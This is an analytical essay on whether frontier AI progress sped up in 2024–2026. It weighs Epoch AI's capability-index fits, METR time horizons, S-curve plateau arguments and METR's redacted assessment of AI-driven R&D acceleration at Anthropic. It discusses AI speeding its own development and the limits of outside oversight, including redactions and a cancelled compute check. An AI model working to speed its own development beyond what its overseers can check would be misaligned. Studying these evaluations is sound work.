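How much an alarm should change a forecast depends on how likely an acceleration seemed beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance that the pace of progress had doubled. If a method detects every real doubling but has the 38% false-alarm rate from the simulations, an alarm raises the probability only to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. An alarm from a stricter test, which has a 5% false-alarm rate but detects only 58% of real doublings, raises it to 56%.

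Both kinds of error can throw a forecast off by a lot. If doubling times fall from seven months to four and a forecaster doesn't notice for a year, the actual time horizon will be 2.4 times what the forecaster expects. Wrongly adopting the faster trend can also cause a large error, since in Kokotajlo's steady-growth calculation, switching to that trend brought the full automation of coding forward by four years.

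If p is the probability that the acceleration is real, acting on it makes sense when p times the harm from missing it is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from acting on a false alarm. If missing a real acceleration would do four times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, the threshold for p is 20%, and even the weak alarm justifies action. This might apply to an inexpensive precaution, such as testing more models. If acting on a false alarm would do four times as much harm, as with an expensive policy that is hard to reverse, the threshold is 80%, and neither alarm is enough on its own.

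## Early 2026: evidence of a speed-up and the case for levelling off

In early 2026, researchers drew opposite conclusions from much the same data on AI models. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up markedly in 2024, and METR's revised time horizons also indicated a speed-up. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that time horizons were following an S-curve and might soon level off.

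### A faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score of any model when they were released. It fitted two connected straight lines to those scores and tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The date with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

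The evidence for a break in the ECI trend was moderate. A two-line fit had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line, with the break date counted as a parameter. Epoch AI converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the scores are 5.7 times as likely if the trend broke as if it didn't. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now put 85% on a break, and someone who gave it a 10% chance should now give it 39%.

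The size and date of the change are less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% ranges put the new rate at 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one and the break between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare its two-line fit with a smooth upward curve, which can look like a sharp break.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison using four measures: the ECI, the log of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

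| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Progress continues at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models follow separate lines, which can differ in height and slope |
| Line with up to one break | The rate changes once, if the BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented line | The rate rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
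| Power law | Progress is proportional to a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | The rate rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | The rate becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later AI models, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For time horizons, it first fitted each curve to the data up to January 2024 and measured the errors in the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until it reached the end of the data. A curve that fits noise does badly on this test, so extra parameters help only if they capture a pattern that continues in later data.

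The reasoning split had the smallest errors on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump (a level shift) and then improved two to three times as fast as other models (a slope change). A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML.

The method shows that forecasters who assumed a constant rate would have made larger errors on those three measures than those who allowed for a speed-up. It can't show which kind of speed-up occurred, because accelerating curves differ very little over six months. Suppose the ECI is rising by 14 points a year. One forecaster expects that rate to continue, and another expects it to increase by 4 points a year every year. After six months their predictions differ by half a point, while the 90% range for one recent model's score is about four to six points wide. After four years the predictions differ by 32 points,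 about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two years later.

To test the ranking's stability, Epoch AI reran the comparison, leaving out one observation or one block of data each time. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. Several accelerating curves performed well on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI did not settle on a growth rate.

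The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

The three measures that sped up are also not independent of each other. They cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

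WeirdML could be an example of this. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a test could easily miss a real change.

### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI mainly attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. It adds that the label covers several changes that happened within a few months, as companies used more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

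The best-fitting break in the ECI came five months before the first reasoning models, partly because the fit requires the lines before and after the break to meet. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines, which rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that allows no jump will therefore tend to put the break several months too early.

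But models without reasoning seem to have sped up as well. In the same update, the best non-reasoning score was 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus), then rose 11 points in a year to 137.6 (GPT-4.5). The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning trend. The flat year may partly reflect measurement error, because the 90% range for GPT-4's score is nine points wide. If the flat year was real, reasoning models can't fully explain the speed-up, and something else was already improving AI in spring 2024. One possible cause is heavier use of reinforcement learning, which companies can also apply to models that don't produce long chains of reasoning.

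Some of the apparent speed-up in time horizons in 2024 could be due to the choice of tasks. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier gain between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024.

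If that were the main cause, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, horizons rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 eleven months later, doubling about every four months. The ECI also sped up, and it doesn't use human task times.

### How METR's revision steepened its trend

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with its larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

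Most of this change came from METR re-measuring largely the same models rather than from new progress. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising those for later ones makes the trend line steeper.

A comparison of two models illustrates the effect. GPT-4 came out 986 days before Opus 4.5. On the old estimates, horizons grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes between the two releases, which is 5.7 doublings of 172 days each. Correcting only GPT-4's estimate, to 3.5 minutes, gives 6.4 doublings of 155 days each. Raising Opus 4.5's estimate to 320 minutes as well shortens the doubling time only to about 151 days. In this comparison, the correction to GPT-4 accounts for more than four fifths of the change.

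The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. METR had not re-estimated GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but its estimates fell for models in the middle of the period and rose for the most recent ones. The points therefore fitted a straight line slightly less well, which made a recent speed-up look more likely.

METR considers the new tasks an improvement. They include 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, and they narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, in which case each doubling time is right for its own set of tasks.

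Opus 4.5's revised horizon is about five doublings short of one working month (167 hours). Models would reach that horizon in September 2027 if each doubling took 131 days, or in February 2028 if each took 165 days.

### Fitting an S-curve to the same horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's original estimates to argue that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve in their time-horizon paper but found that its midpoint would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

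An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models had horizons of about 100 minutes in June 2025, so this curve levels off at roughly three and a half hours.

Their main proposal divides a model's ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning part is zero for models that don't use it. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base part passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the reasoning part would do so in June 2026. They attribute progress to bigger models and datasets until scaling them became too expensive, and to reasoning after that. Their curve stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough.

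Multiplying the two parts lets a series of S-curves look like steady growth. When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add up, so a new technology can make up for an older one that is levelling off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off.

A straight line on METR's log chart is therefore compatible with Ge and colleagues' account of the past. The disagreement is over whether the next breakthrough will arrive in time, as extending METR's line assumes. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they leave the chance of another one to people who know the technology, because it can't be estimated by fitting a curve to past models.

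### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Let H be the ceiling of an S-curve, m the date of its midpoint and d its doubling time at the start. Then the horizon at time t is:

h(t) = H / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

Long before the midpoint, the power of two is so large that adding one to it makes almost no difference. The formula is then nearly H × 2^((t − m)/d), which is ordinary exponential growth. As a fraction of this exponential, the S-curve is 1 / (1 + 2^((t − m)/d)).

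| Date | How far the S-curve is below the exponential |
|---|---|
| 5 doubling times before the midpoint | 3% |
| 3 before | 11% |
| 2 before | 20% |
| 1 before | 33% |
| At the midpoint | 50% |
| 1 after | 67% |
| 3 after | 89% |

With a seven-month doubling time, the curves are only 11% apart 21 months before the midpoint. METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two, and the gap doesn't get that large until the midpoint. Combining estimates for several models can reveal a smaller gap, but only if the early growth rate was steady, and growth in 2024 gives reason to doubt that it was.

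The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Moving the midpoint one doubling time later doubles the ceiling but hardly changes the early part of the curve. Until progress nears the midpoint, the same data can fit a ceiling of 20 hours or 2,000.

### Comparing the errors of the two curves

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted horizon and METR's estimate. Its square root gives the size of a typical error.

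| Curve | Parameters | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 6 | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 14 | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 6 | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The two-part S-curve has a smaller error than METR's exponential but uses four more parameters. With 15 models, the better fit lowers the BIC by 15 × ln(340/204), or 7.7, while the extra parameters raise it by 4 × ln(15), or 10.8. A lower BIC is preferred, so by this rough calculation the simpler exponential is slightly better.

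The single S-curve has only one more parameter than the exponential, so the BIC would strongly favor it. Its advantage comes largely from measuring errors in minutes. METR fitted its line to the logs of the horizons, so errors of the same proportion count equally. In minutes, a 10% miss on a model with a 160-minute horizon counts as much as estimating GPT-4's horizon at 21 minutes instead of five. The latest few models therefore determine the result. Ge and colleagues also fitted the single S-curve by minimizing errors in minutes, which gave it another advantage over METR's line.

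The curve's typical miss of five minutes is also suspiciously small. METR's original 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so a curve that passes this close to the estimates is probably fitting some of the noise.

The large error in the last row is not evidence against exponential growth either. That curve becomes an ordinary exponential when its reasoning part is set to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve exactly. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part curves to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of minimizing the error shown in the table.

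Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they fitted it to. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a confident forecast. As they say, the real test is how well each curve predicts later models.

### The limit on expanding reinforcement learning

A separate argument for a slowdown doesn't depend on fitting an S-curve. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it took a small share of their training compute, so the fast growth it brought should fade once that share is large.

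Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one unit on reinforcement learning. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by 9%, from 101 units to 110. A second tenfold expansion raises it by 82%, from 110 to 200. A third multiplies it by 5.5, from 200 to 1,100. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole training budget.

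By mid-2025 some companies may already have been near that point. In notes to its data on AI models, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, it estimated between 10% and 100%, taking the upper end from a slide xAI showed at the launch. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain in capability, progress should slow once these increases become expensive.

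That condition is the weak point of the argument, because better training tasks or algorithms could get more out of the same compute, and estimates of how much companies spend are rough. The argument also predicts a return to the older growth rate, whereas the S-curve predicts that growth will stop.

Even a temporary speed-up would leave a lasting gain. If horizons double every three and a half months for two years instead of every seven months, they end up about ten times as long as they would have been, which equals two extra years of progress at the old rate.

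### What happened by November 2026

The single S-curve came into doubt almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. On the same tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, well above the curve's ceiling of roughly 210 minutes. The interval was very wide, with a lower end of 110 minutes, so this one result could have been a measurement error. Later results are much harder to explain that way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November, on a new set of harder tasks.

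The two-part curve allowed more growth, but probably not that much. In June 2026 it was close to METR's long-run trend, which implies a horizon of a little over five hours. By then, both parts would have reached at least half their maximum, so together they could raise the horizon less than fourfold from there, to about 22 hours at most. The likely ceiling was much lower, since the base part was a year and a half past its midpoint. The new tasks make this comparison inexact, but horizons show no sign of levelling off, and Kinniment and colleagues found them still doubling about every 3.6 months.

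On the ECI, which provides a separate check, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's September data had beaten it by mid-August. A two-month pause was not unusual, because the record was still within the 90% range around Epoch AI's straight-line trend for reasoning models. The trend had reached 164.5 by then, and the range went down to 161.2. Anyone expecting a plateau from June could still have seen the pause as the start of one.

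The pause then ended. Lee gave OpenAI's new model a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 166 and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. The straight line predicted 167 for that week, with a range of 164 to 173.

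Differences of a point or two on the index mean little. Lee had put Fable 5.1 at 164, two points lower than the October figure for the same model. Scores can shift whenever Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in how the index is calculated.

The ECI data don't show continuing acceleration either. The best reasoning score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This fits a lasting slope change in 2024 better than it fits the fastest-accelerating of Epoch AI's eight curves, though less than two years of data can't rule out a slight acceleration. The slowdown expected from the limits on reinforcement learning has so far not appeared in these scores.

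Progress may look different on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

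These results support Epoch AI's warning in April that the speed-up might be limited to work that a computer can check. They are weaker evidence for a plateau, because Hong measured how good the models were at a single point in time, and Naam's growth figures cover only four months, which is too short to distinguish a recent slowdown from a rate that was always lower.

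## Spring to autumn 2026: one large jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model scored about 161 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 14 to 16 points a year, so an eight-point gain would normally have taken six or seven months.

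The AECI is built the same way as Epoch AI's index, the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

To look for a speed-up, Anthropic fitted two connected straight lines to its scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The result depended heavily on where the lines met. When they met at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. When they met one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. In the second case, the later line covered only two months and depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the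 faster trend would continue.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was close to the old trend. The trend line through Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

### What a larger model would explain

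A bigger training run could explain this difference. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount, it would have reached new capabilities sooner but could not keep increasing compute at that rate, so this would be a level shift.

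Outside estimates of the training compute didn't settle the question. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that the run took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest runs. But a run that fits the industry trend can still use much more compute than the same company's earlier runs.

Todd considered other explanations. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals after lagging on the ECI. AI could be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make each further doubling of the time horizon easier. Or AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were advancing three times as fast. Todd thought a fluke, a catch-up or an unusually large training run was most likely, but concluded that it was too early to tell.

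An outside conversion of Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI put it roughly on the industry's trend. The conversion started from Anthropic's own scores, so, as a commenter pointed out to Todd, it was not independent evidence against a speed-up. A score can be far above one company's trend and still close to the industry's if that company had been behind.

The explanations led to different predictions for Anthropic's next models. The table uses the old slope of 13.6 points a year and, for a slope change, the 28.8 points a year that Anthropic got when the lines met at Opus 4.5.

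| What Mythos Preview's score meant | Best model's gain over it after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fluke: later models return to the old line | 1 point | 8 points |
| Level shift: later models stay 5.8 points above the old line | 7 points | 14 points |
| Slope change: growth continues at the new rate | 14 points | 29 points |

A level shift and a slope change predict scores only about 2.5 points apart after two months. That gap is narrower than the 90% range for a single recent ECI score, so if AECI scores are about as precise, the score of one model released in June could not have distinguished the two possibilities. By October the gap would be nearly eight points, which is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

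### Whether AI assistance could have produced the jump

Todd doubted that AI's help to researchers explained Mythos Preview. Researchers built the model with help from earlier models, so its own usefulness couldn't have contributed much. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. In an opt-in poll about Mythos Preview, the 130 responses averaged about a fourfold increase.

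A fourfold uplift speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold uplift produced less than a twofold speed-up, and that a twofold speed-up would take about ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

A simple formula shows how far apart these estimates are. Suppose the speed of progress equals the uplift raised to some power ε:

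speed of progress = uplift^ε

Greenblatt's figures imply an ε of about 0.40, and Anthropic's imply about 0.19. To make progress three times as fast, researchers would need an uplift of about 15x on Greenblatt's figures and more than 300x on Anthropic's. Neither is close to the uplift staff reported for Opus 4.6.

The poll figures were doubtful. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argued that a true fourfold uplift would radically shorten his timelines, and suggested that an outside party survey the staff instead. He estimated the uplift at about 1.6 times, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

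Todd also looked for signs of acceleration outside benchmarks. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total could produce this pattern, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold. Suppose one company earns 4 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

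To tell the explanations apart, Todd recommended checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend on the ECI. He would also watch whether Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about six hours, as its AECI score suggested. METR could not measure the implied 50% horizon of about 40 hours because the longest task in its collection took people 30 hours.

Tests of the next model did not settle the question. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement." Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, so the tests might have missed an above-trend gain.

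### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Much better evidence came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

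METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress could be too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic could have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did, in which case Anthropic's scores might be the better guide.

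METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that a majority of the evidence it found most informative had been redacted. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

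METR's independence also had limits. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The cancellation affects what METR could conclude about Anthropic's priorities more than it affects METR's estimate of the pace.

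### Why METR rejected a jump alone

A single jump can look like a steeper slope when a forecaster fits two connected lines. Suppose Anthropic had produced one model a month from November 2025 to October 2026, with the first five on the old line and the other seven exactly 5.8 points above it. A new line forced to meet the old one in October 2025 would rise by about 20 points a year, or 1.5 times the old rate, even though the underlying slope never changed. A single jump could therefore account for more than half of the extra growth in METR's main estimate, and the ratio of 1.5 would match the bottom of METR's 95% interval.

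Testing whether the slope had also changed required several scores from after the jump, and METR had access to those of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a jump at Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models' scores kept rising too steeply to fit that view. Adding them raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a recent Haiku model.

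dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scores that differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The unreleased and public models could be different versions of the same underlying models, in which case the unreleased scores would give METR little extra information about the slope.

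METR had some separate evidence about one of these two, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic, so it was only partly independent of the company's view.

### A jump and a slope change together

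dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. Allowing both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change in slope fitted the data well, with growth after the jump 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, the ratio was 1.69. The delay allows time for researchers to learn to use a new model and for their work to affect later ones.

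These ratios are lower than METR's 1.9, but dprkay's lines for the Mythos models rise by 27 to 29 points a year, close to METR's figure of about 29. The ratios therefore seem to differ mostly because of the slopes before the break. When the break is at Mythos Preview in 2026, the strong models of late 2025 count towards the old trend and make it steeper, whereas METR's analysis counts them towards the new one. A forecaster could disagree with METR about how much progress sped up and still make nearly the same forecast for Anthropic's next model.

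The combined reading is plausible because reasoning models had earlier brought both a one-off jump and faster growth on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined in April. But dprkay's fits have no published error ranges, and adding a jump makes it easier for a line to match a small number of noisy scores. The reanalysis shows that METR's data can support a smaller slope change, but not that this is the better explanation.

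The smaller Opus models complicate both accounts. Dprkay estimates that recent Opus models were improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. At those rates, a five-point gap like the one between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview would close in about eight or nine months. The larger models can then stay ahead only if one of the two lines changes slope. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic is using the larger models to train the smaller ones, which would make some of the recent Opus gains a temporary catch-up.

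METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speed-up, but that is also consistent with a jump. Compute could have kept growing at the same pace while Anthropic divided it differently between models. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview might have received an ordinary amount for its date, while Opus 4.7 received unusually little. That would have put Mythos Preview further ahead.

### Whether Anthropic sped up later than OpenAI

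METR's ratio also depends on which company's past it uses as a baseline. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, breaks down the public ECI by company. The 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change that year. Anthropic's growth roughly doubled only in late 2025, a change visible in the public data alone.

So each company about doubled its pace once, at different times, and the pace of the best models overall did not double twice. This would help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that the best public ECI scores have risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

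Nostalgebraist concluded that Anthropic's change in trend could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had seen a year earlier. In that case the change would be real but would not be evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's pace might then stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did, rather than keep increasing.

This explanation can fit METR's finding on compute, because a company could expand reinforcement learning by moving compute away from pretraining, without its total compute growing any faster. METR saw how Anthropic's training compute was divided, but its public findings don't include those details. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR gave factors other than AI a larger role in the gains of late 2025 than in more recent ones.

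Training aimed at benchmarks could also make the speed-up look larger than it is. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists this among METR's reasons that its estimate could be too high. The effect of such training would have to grow over time to create a false speed-up, and it would need to add about 14 points in one year to explain the whole difference between 15 and 29 points a year. That seems a lot for an index of hundreds of benchmarks, but such training could easily explain part of the difference.

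### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. EconoTimes reports that METR lacked decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls, some put AI's effect as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. One researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, but Anthropic redacted it. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

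If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI added 0.8 times the old rate. Without that addition, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The multiplier would be somewhat higher measured against having no AI at all, because AI already gave researchers some help before October 2025.

The two baselines matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a "dramatic acceleration." In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests could no longer measure further improvements.

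*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A figure this uncertain and this close to the threshold is weak evidence that Anthropic was below it.

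In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

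Several quantities that people describe as a speed-up are easy to confuse:

| Estimate | What is being compared | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | Their productivity with Mythos Preview and without AI | About 4 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | The same | About 1.6 |
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Its pace of research with and without AI | Below 2 |
| METR, November 2026 | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 and before | 1.9 |
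| METR, November 2026 | The same, including all developers' models | 1.4 |

Code output is similarly hard to convert into a measure of progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. It also identifies "two inflection points" in the code data, one in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself and another in 2026 when Claude began to work alone for longer. These are changes in how much code people produced, and the AECI need not have changed slope at the same times.

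Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that the eightfold rise nonetheless implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, so the true uplift is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. On Greenblatt's figures, even a twofold uplift would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

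METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on staff surveys in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended better surveys, along with other evidence that could reveal a speed-up earlier.

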